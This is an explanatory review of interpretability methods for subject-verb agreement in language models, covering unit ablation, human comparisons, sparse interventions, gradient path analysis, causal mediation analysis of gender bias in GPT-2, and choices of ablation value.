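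The evidence that unit 815 causes these errors is indirect, because Lakretz and colleagues ran their ablations only on sentences with a single dependency. One could test the claim directly by switching the unit off in "The boys that the farmer near the father watches", where "father" is singular and so doesn't favor the wrong verb, "watch". If the stored number of "boys" causes the errors, the model should make fewer errors on "watches" with the unit off.

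### Italian speakers on the same sentences

The 61 participants were native Italian speakers studying psychology at the University of Milano-Bicocca. Each read 540 sentences over two sessions, one word every half second. A third were acceptable, a third had a verb with the wrong number, and a third were fillers, many with other kinds of mistakes. Participants pressed a key as soon as they noticed a violation and judged the whole sentence at the end. Lakretz and colleagues counted missed number violations as errors, because they knew which of the two verbs was wrong in those sentences.

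They made two predictions that should hold if people also rely on a very small store for agreement. In long nested sentences whose subjects differ in number, people should miss more violations on the embedded verb than on the main verb. People should also do worse on the embedded verb when its dependency is long than when it is short.

The following table compares the results for sentences in which the two subjects differ in number.

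| Sentence type and verb | Italian LSTM | Italian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Successive, embedded verb | almost no errors | few errors |
| Nested, main verb | better than chance | fewer errors than on the embedded verb |
| Short nested, embedded verb | many errors, but better than chance | more errors than on the main verb |
| Long nested, embedded verb | worse than chance | more errors than on the main verb, but slightly better than chance |

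The first prediction held. A mismatch between the two subjects raised the error rate more on the embedded verb than on the main verb, both in long nested sentences (p = 0.008) and in short ones (p = 0.02). The second prediction failed because, although people made more errors when the embedded dependency was long, a mismatch did not increase errors significantly more than in the short version. On the long embedded dependency, the model fell below chance, while people stayed only marginally above it (p = 0.028).

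Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the model and people may differ only in degree. The model can manage one long dependency but fails on two, while people might not fail until three.

The error rates are not quite equivalent, however, because the model chose between two verb forms before the verb appeared, while a person had to notice a wrong verb after reading it. People can also miss a violation when their attention lapses, which probably explains why they made some errors even on the easy successive sentences.

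### Deeper nesting, and transformers

The prediction assumes that a long-range unit can hold only one grammatical number at a time. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) found in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* that this need not be true. They trained six kinds of recurrent network on an artificial language with noun-like and verb-like words that agree in number, and filler words that have no number. This let them control nesting depth separately from dependency length. All six handled longer dependencies than they had seen in training, but none reliably handled deeper nesting, not even those with a built-in memory stack.

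In one LSTM trained on deeply nested sentences, they ablated each unit in turn. At a depth of three, ablating unit 23 brought accuracy close to chance on the middle and outermost verbs when their subjects were singular. No single ablation had such an effect on the innermost verb, presumably because several short-range units stored the number of the latest noun. The activity of unit 23 before each of the three verbs also reflected the grammatical number of that verb's subject.

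A unit can do this by storing different nouns at different scales. For example, it could store the latest noun as 1 if plural and −1 if singular, and the noun before it at a tenth of that scale. A value of 0.9 would then mean a plural preceded by a singular. The code in unit 23 broke down over longer distances. With 12 filler words between successive nouns and verbs, the unit no longer kept the outer noun's number clearly, even at a depth of two. These networks were also small, with at most 32 units per layer, and were trained on far more nesting than Wikipedia contains. Having few units is therefore not enough to predict the failure in Italian, which also depends on what unit 815 stores and when.

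Transformers, unlike LSTMs, do not have to compress earlier words into a fixed set of memory units. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and two versions of RoBERTa, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In sentences like "The keys that the man holds are", the English transformers were nearly perfect on the embedded verb, "holds", in almost every condition, and clearly better than the English LSTM on the sentence as a whole. When a three-word phrase was added, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", all of them fell below chance on "holds", but the GPT-2 models remained above chance on the main verb, "are".

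For GPT-2, the collapse occurred only when a singular embedded subject came between two plural nouns. RoBERTa and the English LSTM also failed on the reverse pattern, as in "The key that the men near the cabinet hold". The GPT-2 models generally favoured plural verbs, so their failure may come from both this bias and interference from either of the other nouns. The experiment measured only which verbs the models chose and did not identify the cause.

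Larger transformers may not fail at all if they get some examples first. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes experiments by Lampinen (2024) on the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla. With only two example sentences in the prompt, the smaller version did at least as well as people on nested agreement, and the larger one outperformed people on almost all the structures. Lampinen argues that earlier comparisons were uneven because people received instructions and the models did not. In the Italian experiment, participants also had 40 practice sentences at the start of each session and feedback after every sentence, while the LSTM had neither.

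### What the successful prediction adds

Lakretz and colleagues' account of the long-range units implied that the model would fail on the shorter of two nested dependencies, and it did. This result is evidence that they had not simply tailored the account to the sentences that inspired it. It also makes it less likely that the ablations caused damage only because they set a unit to an unusual value.

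The success is weaker evidence about people. GPT-2 and RoBERTa also do poorly on the embedded verb, but they lack the LSTM's gates and memory cells, so systems that work differently can make similar errors. Nobody has ablated or recorded a comparable unit in the participants' brains. The extra difficulty of the long embedded dependency, which was the result that depended most directly on a very small long-range store, did not reach significance in people.

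Theories without number units can also explain the result that did hold. One such theory treats sentence comprehension as a series of memory retrievals, in which a reader who reaches a verb can retrieve the wrong noun if it has some of the right features. Simulations based on this theory predict longer processing times on embedded verbs than on main verbs, partly because the reader has to retrieve an extra element of the relative clause. Lakretz and colleagues note that this fits their data, although turning processing times into error rates would require new simulations.

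People and models may also make similar errors because of different kinds of limits. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) attributes people's trouble with sentences like "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" to limits of memory and processing, which can hide what they know about grammar. It argues that current language models have no comparable gap between knowledge and performance. The errors also do not always match. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), most of the transformers predicted that an attractor would make a wrong verb easier to read after a plural subject, but the human data did not show this effect.

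## Searching for sets of units by optimisation and by gradients

Ablating units one at a time can miss units that matter only in combination, and testing every combination is impractical. An LSTM with 1,300 units has 844,350 pairs of units, about 365 million sets of three and about 118 billion sets of four, and each set would need its own run over thousands of sentences. Gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each unit would affect the output, are faster because researchers can compute them for all units at once.

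Several groups used gradients on the English LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues had studied. De Cao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could reverse the verb's number. Lu and colleagues traced how the subject's number reaches the verb. An earlier study used a probe to adjust the whole hidden state partway through a sentence.

### Learning which units to change, and to what value

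De Cao and colleagues train two lists with one number per unit. The mask m has a 1 for each unit to change and a 0 for each unit to leave alone, and b holds the replacement values. The new hidden state is

ĥ = (1 − m) × h + m × b

If three units have outputs of 0.3, −0.8 and 0.1, the mask is 0, 1, 0, and the replacement value for the second unit is 0.99, the new outputs are 0.3, 0.99 and 0.1. The method uses one mask and one set of values for all sentences with a singular verb, and another mask and set of values for all sentences with a plural verb, so it cannot tailor the change to a single sentence.

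Training minimises the ratio of the probability of the verb form the model originally preferred to the probability of the other form. A ratio below 1 means that the intervention has made the other form more probable.

Changing hundreds of units would make this easy, so De Cao and colleagues also limit the L0 norm of the mask, the number of nonzero entries. They enforce the limit with a multiplier λ. Each selected unit adds λ to the loss, and λ grows during training while the set is too large.

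A count changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. The solution is to make each mask entry random during training, using the Hard Concrete distribution. For each unit, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

s = σ((ln u − ln(1 − u) + γ) / τ)

where γ is a learned number for that unit and τ is a fixed setting. It then stretches the range of s to slightly below zero and replaces any negative result with 0. With a stretch of 0.1, the mask entry is the larger of 0 and 1.1s − 0.1, so an s of 0.05 gives exactly 0 and an s of 0.8 gives 0.78. An entry can therefore be exactly zero, while the probability that it is zero changes smoothly with γ and has a gradient. Training raises γ for units that help flip the verb and lowers it for the rest. A further constraint discourages values between 0 and 1. At the end, entries with an expected value above 0.5 become 1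 and all others become 0.

### Two to six units are enough to flip the verb

De Cao and colleagues trained the interventions on 11,000 of the template sentences from Lakretz and colleagues and evaluated them on another 1,000. The single-step version changes the chosen units only when the model reads the subject, while the every-step version holds them at the learned values for every word before the verb. Some runs also penalised changes to the model's other predictions, measured by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.

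| Intervention | Verbs flipped | Units | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, no penalty | 90.9% | 5.7 | 0.034 |
| Single-step, with penalty | 91.5% | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| Every-step, no penalty | 96.8% | 2.0 | 0.131 |
| Every-step, with penalty | 95.8% | 2.0 | 0.084 |

In the every-step version, all ten runs selected the same two units, 79 and 776. Unit 776 is the plural unit from the ablation study. No run selected unit 988, the singular unit. This is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the limit on set size makes the search less likely to select a unit that adds nothing once two others have flipped the verb.

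The single-step version selected mostly different units. Four first-layer units (79, 93, 498 and 630) appeared in all ten runs, and a fifth (571) appeared in eight. Unit 776 appeared in two runs and unit 988 in one. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the first-layer units set up the memory of the subject's number, which the model then keeps elsewhere. This fits the LSTM's equations, because the intervention changes a unit's output h but not its cell value c. A long-range unit would compute its next output from an intact memory, so changing its output once would have little effect.

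The method also worked on five models that De Cao and colleagues trained from different starting weights. Single-step interventions in these models flipped 88.7 percent of verbs, using 4.7 units on average.

### Comparison with other ways of searching

De Cao and colleagues compared their single-step search with REINFORCE and Integrated Gradients. REINFORCE, an older way to optimise yes-or-no choices, tries random masks and makes those that score well more likely. Integrated Gradients scores each unit by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the unit's actual value.

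| Method | Verbs flipped | Units | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete mask | 91.5% | 5.7 | 0.5 hours |
| REINFORCE, strict limit | 87.6% | 6.0 | 3.6 hours |
| REINFORCE, loose limit | 100% | 20 | 5.2 hours |
| Integrated Gradients, top 7 | 22.5% | 7 | not given |
| Integrated Gradients, top 26 | 31.5% | 26 | not given |

The method's advantage over REINFORCE is mainly speed, since the two found sets of nearly the same size under the strict limit. The comparison with Integrated Gradients is less fair, because De Cao and colleagues set the units it ranked highest to zero but gave the units their own method chose values trained to flip the verb. The gap of 60 points or more therefore reflects both the choice of units and the choice of replacement values. Learning replacement values for the top Integrated Gradients units as well would have separated the two effects.

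### Do the units have any other role?

De Cao and colleagues conclude from their results with the KL penalty that the units "do not play any other discernible role". If the selected units had another role, penalising changes to other predictions should have forced the search to use different units or to flip fewer verbs, and it did neither. In the every-step version, the penalty reduced the divergence by about a third, and two units were still sufficient.

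A divergence of 0.035 is equivalent to changing the probabilities of two equally likely words to 63 and 37 percent, and one of 0.084 to changing them to about 70 and 30 percent. The measured divergences are averages over all positions in the sentence, including the verb, which the intervention is meant to change. The effect on the other words is therefore fairly small, at least in the single-step version. But an average over sentences can hide a large effect in a few places, and the test did not separately measure other constructions that depend on number, such as "these keys".

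In the paper's second task, the intervention had to change the pronoun in sentences such as "The ranger yelled because he". The single-step version succeeded in 93.9 percent of cases, using 5.3 units on average. None of the units selected for pronouns was also selected for agreement, in either version. This is some independent evidence that the agreement units do not simply control whichever word comes next.

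### Following the subject's number along paths

Lu and colleagues began by measuring how much the subject's number contributes to the choice of verb form, rather than by searching for an intervention. For a subject such as "boys", they averaged the word vectors of "boy" and "boys" to get a number-neutral vector, then moved in small steps from it to the vector for "boys". At each step they computed the gradient of the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms.

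The chain rule splits this gradient into contributions from separate paths through the gates and cell values. Each path contributes the product of the gradients along it. If a change of 1 in the subject changes a cell value by 0.5, and a change of 1 in that cell value changes the score difference by 2, the path contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1.

One path always carried the largest share of the positive influence. It enters the first layer's memory at the subject, passes straight into the second layer's memory, stays there from word to word, and leaves at the verb. When the verb directly followed the subject, there were 16 paths, and this one carried 47 percent of the positive influence for singular subjects and 33 percent for plural ones. With a phrase like "near the cars" in between, there were 6,946 paths, and its share fell to 10 percent for singular subjects and 5 percent for plural ones. An additional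 adverb raised the number of paths to 41,561 and lowered the shares to 7 and 3 percent. These shares are large for one path among thousands, but the other paths together carried most of the influence.

Lu and colleagues then divided the part of this path inside the second layer's memory into 650 separate paths, one per unit. Units 776 and 988 stood out. Because they divided only the second layer's part, they could not have found unit 79 or the other first-layer units that De Cao and colleagues found.

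Gradients describe the effects of small changes, so Lu and colleagues also intervened on the network by fixing parts of it at their average values and measuring accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy over all combinations of singular and plural nouns.

| What still varies with the sentence | "near the cars" | With an adverb added |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87% | 96% |
| Everything except the subject's main path | 51% | 55% |
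| Everything except the other noun's main path | 93% | 99% |
| Only the subject's main path | 70% | 69% |

Accuracy fell to chance without the subject's main path and was about 70 percent with that path alone, so the path is necessary for good performance but only partly sufficient. On sentences like "The boys near the car greet", removing the subject's path lowered accuracy from 80 to 24 percent, which means that the model usually made the verb agree with the attractor, "car".

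Removing the attractor's path, by contrast, raised accuracy on these sentences from 80 to 92 percent, and from 74 to 94 percent when the subject was singular. This supports the suggestion by Lakretz and colleagues that the model errs when information about the attractor outweighs information about the subject. It is not quite a direct test, because the intervention removed what the attractor adds to memory in every unit, not only in the ten short-range units.

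### Correcting the hidden state with a probe

The earlier study, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), trained probes to predict the verb's number from the hidden outputs and cell values of both layers, without trying to select units. In sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb, the probes were less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, so the model seemed to have stored the number badly from the start.

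They therefore paused the model right after the subject, used a probe to predict the number from the current activations, and compared the prediction with the correct answer. They then computed the gradient of the error with respect to the activations, moved the activations a small step to reduce the error, and ran the model on the rest of the sentence.

Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on the original sentences from Gulordava and colleagues and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on the nonsense versions. The first gain is only three more correct answers out of 41. The second is about 18 more out of 369, which is better evidence. The change had little effect on how well the model predicted other words. Probes also remained more accurate at later words, including probes on the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly.

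The intervention requires knowing the right answer, so it cannot repair a model in ordinary use. It is useful as evidence that the direction a probe uses also affects the verb. Testing a push of the same size in a random direction, or towards the wrong number, would have strengthened this evidence by showing that the gain depends on that direction. The method also changes thousands of activations slightly, so it cannot show which units matter.

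### Values the model may never produce

Like the probe correction, the search by De Cao and colleagues shows that an intervention can control the verb, but not that the model normally controls it the same way. A trained replacement value could put the network into a state that no real sentence produces, and the network's response to that state might have little to do with agreement.

The learned values give some cause for concern because most are very close to 1 or −1, limits that an LSTM unit's output can approach but never reach. In the every-step version, unit 776 stays at about −0.99 for one direction of change and +0.99 for the other, even at words before the subject. When Lakretz and colleagues recorded this unit, it stored a plural as a negative value and took in little for a singular subject, so a constant +0.99 has no obvious counterpart in their account.

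The paper's controls partly address this objection. The small KL divergence makes it unlikely that the intervention damages the network in general, and the retrained models make it unlikely that the result is a fluke of one set of weights. Zero ablation, which involves no learned values, had already shown that unit 776 is important. But when Lakretz and colleagues ablated each unit in turn, they found no exceptional effect for unit 79, so although it can help flip the verb, the model does not depend on it alone. A direct check would be to give units 79 and 776 the values they take on the other sentence of a minimal pair and count how many verbs still flip.

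Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that replacing individual units, even with natural values, will eventually create unnatural combinations for almost any shape of natural activity. Suppose that all natural states of two units lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two of them. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is at a distance of 1.41. They call such a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use.

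In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily optimisation exploits such pathways. They planted hidden pathways in four transformers, including GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B, ensuring that none was active on any test sentence. They then trained interventions that swap a learned direction in the activations. When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their usual range, 81 to 100 percent of the successful interventions on a task with "he" and "she" worked mainly through those pathways.

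Such pathways seem to be rare in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30 percent of the successes on agreement did so when they barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their check can miss unnatural combinations of individually normal values, and they did not test LSTMs. The results make the objection less worrying for most of these models but do not settle it for unit 79.

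Searches that learn only a mask, with no replacement values, face a related problem. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) trained masks over the weights of GPT-2 Small and Medium and found circuits for agreement. But *Break It Down* (2023) cautions that a trained mask can find a working subnetwork even in a network with random weights. Ablation exposes such a subnetwork, because removing it does not damage the behaviour as one would expect if the network relied on it.

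*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component with a learned constant, chosen to do the least damage to the model's predictions. Any remaining drop in performance must then come from the loss of information rather than from a badly chosen constant.

### The same idea in current transformers

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, extend the search to transformers with three to eight billion parameters. Their "neurons" are components of the attention heads' outputs, taken before the model adds them to the residual stream. Each model has about 70,000 to 147,000 of these neurons. They aim to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt.

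Ernst and colleagues first record how each neuron's average activation differs between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none. They then use a gradient estimate to pick the neurons whose differences should help most. Over up to 50 rounds, they refine which neurons to change and how strongly, under a fixed limit on the number of neurons. For each neuron, they learn a multiple of the measured difference. This ties the change more closely to the model's real activity than a free replacement value would, although a large enough multiple can still push the activation outside its natural range.

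Refinement is necessary because neurons interact. If an output is the product of two activations that both equal 1, raising either one to 2 adds 1 to the output, but raising both adds 3. Adding up estimates made one neuron at a time gives only 2. With 64 neurons, average accuracy across the three models and two groups of tasks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 with refinement and from 0.53 to 0.74 without it.

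None of the 12 tasks tests agreement. The closest task is changing a present-tense verb to the past tense ("teach" to "taught"), which requires no subject. To apply the method to agreement, one could use the two halves of each minimal pair in place of the prompts with and without examples.

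## Causal mediation analysis and its first use on a language model

An optimiser that sets replacement values freely, like the one De Cao and colleagues used, can arrive at values that no real sentence produces. Causal mediation analysis instead uses counterfactual values and defines exactly what the resulting change in the output measures.

Causal mediation analysis comes from the statistics of medicine and social policy. Vig and colleagues first applied it to language models in 2020, to study gender bias rather than syntax. Finlayson and colleagues later used it to study subject-verb agreement.

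### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) used this example to define how much of the drug's effect is direct and how much goes through the aspirin.

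Let Z(drug) be the amount of aspirin a patient takes when on the drug, and Z(none) the amount the same patient takes without it. Let Y(drug, z) be the patient's recovery with the drug and an amount z of aspirin, and Y(none, z) the recovery with that amount but no drug. E stands for the average over patients. The three effects are:

Total effect: TE = E[Y(drug, Z(drug)) − Y(none, Z(none))]

Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(drug, Z(none)) − Y(none, Z(none))]

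Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(none, Z(drug)) − Y(none, Z(none))]

For the direct effect, every patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, nobody gets the drug, but everyone takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. "Natural" means that each patient's aspirin stays at a level that patient would choose. Fixing one dose for everybody gives a different quantity, the controlled direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding the aspirin constant blocks the route through the aspirin, and no other variable can be held constant to block the direct route.

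The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient normally takes no aspirin, and the drug does nothing without it. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too. But the drug and aspirin together cure the patient, so the total effect is 1.

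Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from drug to no drug. For this patient, the reverse change means withdrawing the drug while keeping the aspirin, which lowers recovery from 1 to 0. The total effect is therefore 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the relation simplifies to TE = NDE + NIE.

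### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

To measure a patient's natural indirect effect, a doctor would have to find out how much aspirin the patient takes while on the drug, then observe the same patient taking that amount without ever having had the drug. Comparing two randomised groups does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken while on the drug.

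Pearl shows that researchers can still estimate the natural direct effect from separate groups if they make a strong assumption. Among patients with the same measured background, the amount of aspirin a patient would take without the drug must be unrelated to how that patient would respond to the drug at any given dose of aspirin. If sicker patients take more aspirin and respond less to the drug, and nobody has measured how sick they are, the estimate will be wrong. No experiment can fully check this assumption, because it concerns two conditions that one patient never experiences together. Estimating the indirect effect requires a corresponding assumption.

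With a trained network, a researcher can run one prompt, record a unit's value, and then run the other prompt with the unit set to that value. The weights stay the same, and nothing else carries over from the first run. The researcher can therefore compute all three effects exactly for that prompt, but their average across prompts still depends on which prompts the researcher chose.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), the shorter conference version of the study, objected that Vig and colleagues had not stated the assumptions of mediation analysis. The reviewer suggested that residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, might violate the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. This would be a serious problem for estimates from observed data, but it does not bias the effects in a network,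 where the researcher sets the unit directly and computes every outcome.

Residual connections affect how to interpret the results. This study counts each component of a layer's vector as a neuron, and the next layer starts from a copy of that vector. Vig and colleagues found that neurons with the same index in neighbouring layers often had similar effects, especially in the higher layers. Such neurons may be carrying the same information rather than making separate contributions.

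### From a nurse to a man

A typical prompt in the study was "The nurse said that". Vig and colleagues divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, here "he", by the probability of the stereotypical one, "she". In their example, the model assigned 3.1 percent to "he" and 22.4 percent to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised "he" to 31.5 percent and lowered "she" to 2.4 percent, a ratio of about 13.1. For professions stereotyped as male, such as "doctor", they replaced the profession with "woman".

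Because the ratio varies widely between prompts, Vig and colleagues measured proportional changes instead of Pearl's plain differences:

effect = (ratio after the intervention / ratio before it) − 1

The total effect in this example is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. For a neuron's indirect effect, the input is "The nurse said that", but the neuron's value at "nurse" is replaced with its value at "man". For its direct effect, the input is "The man said that", but the neuron keeps its value from "nurse".

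On this measure, a neuron that doubles the ratio scores 1, while one that halves it scores −0.5, and no effect can fall below −1. Averages therefore give more weight to increases than to equally strong decreases.

### An invented example in which the effects do not add up

Suppose four runs of a model give the following ratios of "he" to "she".

| Prompt | Neuron's value comes from | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
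| The nurse said that | nurse | 0.2 |
| The man said that | man | 4 |
| The nurse said that | man | 0.5 |
| The man said that | nurse | 3 |

The total effect is 4 / 0.2 − 1 = 19. The natural indirect effect is 0.5 / 0.2 − 1 = 1.5, and the natural direct effect is 3 / 0.2 − 1 = 14. The direct and indirect effects sum to 15.5, which is 3.5 less than the total.

The cause is interaction, meaning that the neuron's effect depends on the rest of the prompt. Changing the neuron from its "nurse" value to its "man" value raises the ratio by 0.3 when the prompt contains "nurse", but by 1 when it contains "man". The difference of 0.7, divided by the starting ratio of 0.2, is the missing 3.5.

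Pearl's general relation still holds. If the neuron keeps its "man" value while the prompt changes from "man" back to "nurse", the ratio falls from 4 to 0.5. This is an effect of −17.5 relative to the starting ratio, and 1.5 − (−17.5) = 19.

The direction of the interaction depends on the scale, so any claim that components reinforce each other needs to include the scale. The neuron alone multiplies the ratio by 2.5, and everything else multiplies it by 15. If these factors combined independently, the ratio would reach 0.2 × 2.5 × 15 = 7.5, but it reaches only 4. The total effect is therefore smaller than the sum of the two parts on a logarithmic scale (3.00 against 3.62) but larger on the ratio scale.

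### How concentrated the effects were

Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They tested OpenAI's GPT-2 in four sizes, along with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. The table compares the effect of changing all neurons at the profession word at once with the sum of the effects of changing them one at a time.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Layers | All neurons together | Sum of single-neuron effects |
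|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 | 6 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 12 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 24 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 36 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 48 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

Changing all neurons together has the same effect as changing the word, so the fourth column also gives the total effect. In a version of GPT-2 small with random weights, the total effect was only 0.12, so the bias comes from training. The averages combine professions with very different effects. In the trained GPT-2 small, the total effect was 129.4 for professions stereotyped as female and 15.2 for those stereotyped as male.

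To measure how concentrated the effect was, Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons by their individual effects and added them to the intervention in groups of 96. In GPT-2 small, the top 4 percent of neurons, roughly 400 out of 10,000, had as large an effect as all the neurons combined. Most of the remaining neurons added little, and many reduced the effect. The top 4 percent are therefore enough to produce the full effect, but the others may still play a part.

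Of these top neurons, 57 percent were in the word embeddings (layer 0) or the first layer. The architecture explains part of this. Replacing the entire embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as swapping the words, so the embedding layer as a whole must account for the total effect. Changing the noun's vector in a later layer cannot affect the information already passed to the following words in earlier layers.

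Vig and colleagues concluded from the gap between the last two columns that neurons act synergistically, but part of this gap may come from the ratio scale. In GPT-2 small, many small effects that sum to 4.0 could raise the ratio by a factor of up to e⁴, or about 55, if they multiplied independently. The actual increase was larger, at 113-fold. For DistilGPT-2, the same calculation gives about 900, far above the actual 132. The calculation is rough because the table contains averages over prompts, but it suggests that the gap alone is not good evidence that neurons reinforce each other.

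For attention heads, the researchers used longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the continuations "was caring", which fits the stereotype of a nurse, and "was screaming", which would make the pronoun refer to the farmer. Here the swap changed "she" to "he", and the mediator was a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. The first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the model.

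One of the strongest heads attended to the person who fit the stereotype, another to the words just after that person, and a third to the other person. The sum of the effects of single heads differed by 0.7 to 11.3 percent from the effect of changing all heads at once, and direct and indirect effects added up approximately to the total. This near-additivity is only weak evidence that the heads work independently, because the total effect in GPT-2 small was only 0.25 on these prompts, and small proportional changes nearly add up even when they multiply. For example, two successive increases of 5 percent give a total increase of 10.25 percent.

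The figure of 0.25 also depends on a filter. Vig and colleagues removed prompts with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive effect, which left 87 of 160 prompts for GPT-2 small. Without the filter, the total effect was 0.115.

In the conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues also replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they". With this swap, only about 30 of the 100 neurons with the largest effects in GPT-2 small were in the embeddings or the first layer. The location of the important neurons therefore depended on what the swap changed, even within this study, and the results for gender do not predict where a model handles grammatical number.

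### Zero, mean or counterfactual

In mediation analysis, the definition of the effect determines which value replaces a unit's activation. Researchers who ablate a unit have to choose that value themselves, and each choice tests something different.

| Replacement value | What the result measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | performance when the unit outputs nothing | the unit may never be near zero |
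| Mean over a set of inputs | performance without the information that varies within the set | the result depends on the set |
| Value from the paired prompt | how far the output follows the feature that differs | requires a closely matched prompt |

Training does not specifically push most transformer activations to average zero. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that when zero is an unusual value, later components may respond to it as a strong signal. The mean is the best general guess at an unseen value. The damage from zeroing an activation can also spread because all later layers read from the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes cutting a model down to the components needed for one task. The researchers had to keep more of the model to maintain performance when they replaced the removed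 components' outputs with zero instead of the mean.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* divides the damage from ablation into deletion, which is the loss of the information the component carried, and spoofing, which is the harm from a replacement value that carries misleading information. To separate the two, Li and Janson subtracted the damage done by their learned constant from the total and attributed the rest to spoofing.

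They tested this on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant, the one that did the least damage, did only 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by those two methods therefore came from the replacement value. The ranking of components by counterfactual replacement had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the ranking by zero ablation, 0.83 with the ranking by mean ablation, and 0.91 with the ranking by the best constant.

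Setting a unit to zero is sometimes a reasonable choice. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image-recognition networks, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean, perhaps because many units in such networks are inactive on most images. Zero may also suit unit 776 in the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied. This unit stores a plural and takes in little when the subject is singular, so setting it to zero may be similar to giving it its value from the singular sentence.

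Mean ablation can set a unit to a value it never takes. If a unit is always near 0.9 for singular subjects and −0.7 for plural ones, for example, its mean could be 0.1. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) therefore proposes using the unit's most common value. Mean ablation also keeps any information that is constant across the reference set, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If a verb follows in every reference sentence, the mean still indicates that a verb is due. This helps when the aim is to isolate number, but if most subjects in the set are singular, the mean will be closer to the singular value.

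A counterfactual value from a minimal pair changes the information about number and leaves most other information in place. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, and all of the benchmark's evaluations rely on counterfactual values. But a large effect from such a value does not show that the model would fail without the unit.

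### Later tests of patching practice

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of producing the second prompt: swapping a key word for a similar one, as Vig and colleagues did, and adding strong random noise to the word's embedding. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", noise made the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL look two to five times as important as the word swap did.

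Zhang and Nanda found one reason to distrust noise, using sentences about two people like those above. Certain heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output, and on normal sentences they gave it 0.58 of their attention on average. After a word swap, they attended to the other name in the same way. After noise, they gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. The researchers then restored the original values of a second group of heads, which guide the first. This fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

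They also advise against measuring effects only by the probability of the right answer. After a word swap, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so a component that normally works against it could lower this by at most 0.03, and one such attention head went undetected as a result. They recommend using the difference in logits instead, because it has no lower limit.

The direction of the replacement also matters. Zhang and Nanda start from the changed prompt and restore a component's original value, whereas the natural indirect effect is measured by starting from the original prompt and inserting the changed value. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, calls restoring "denoising" and inserting "noising". It recommends noising to find components that must stay intact, and denoising to find those that can change the outcome on their own.

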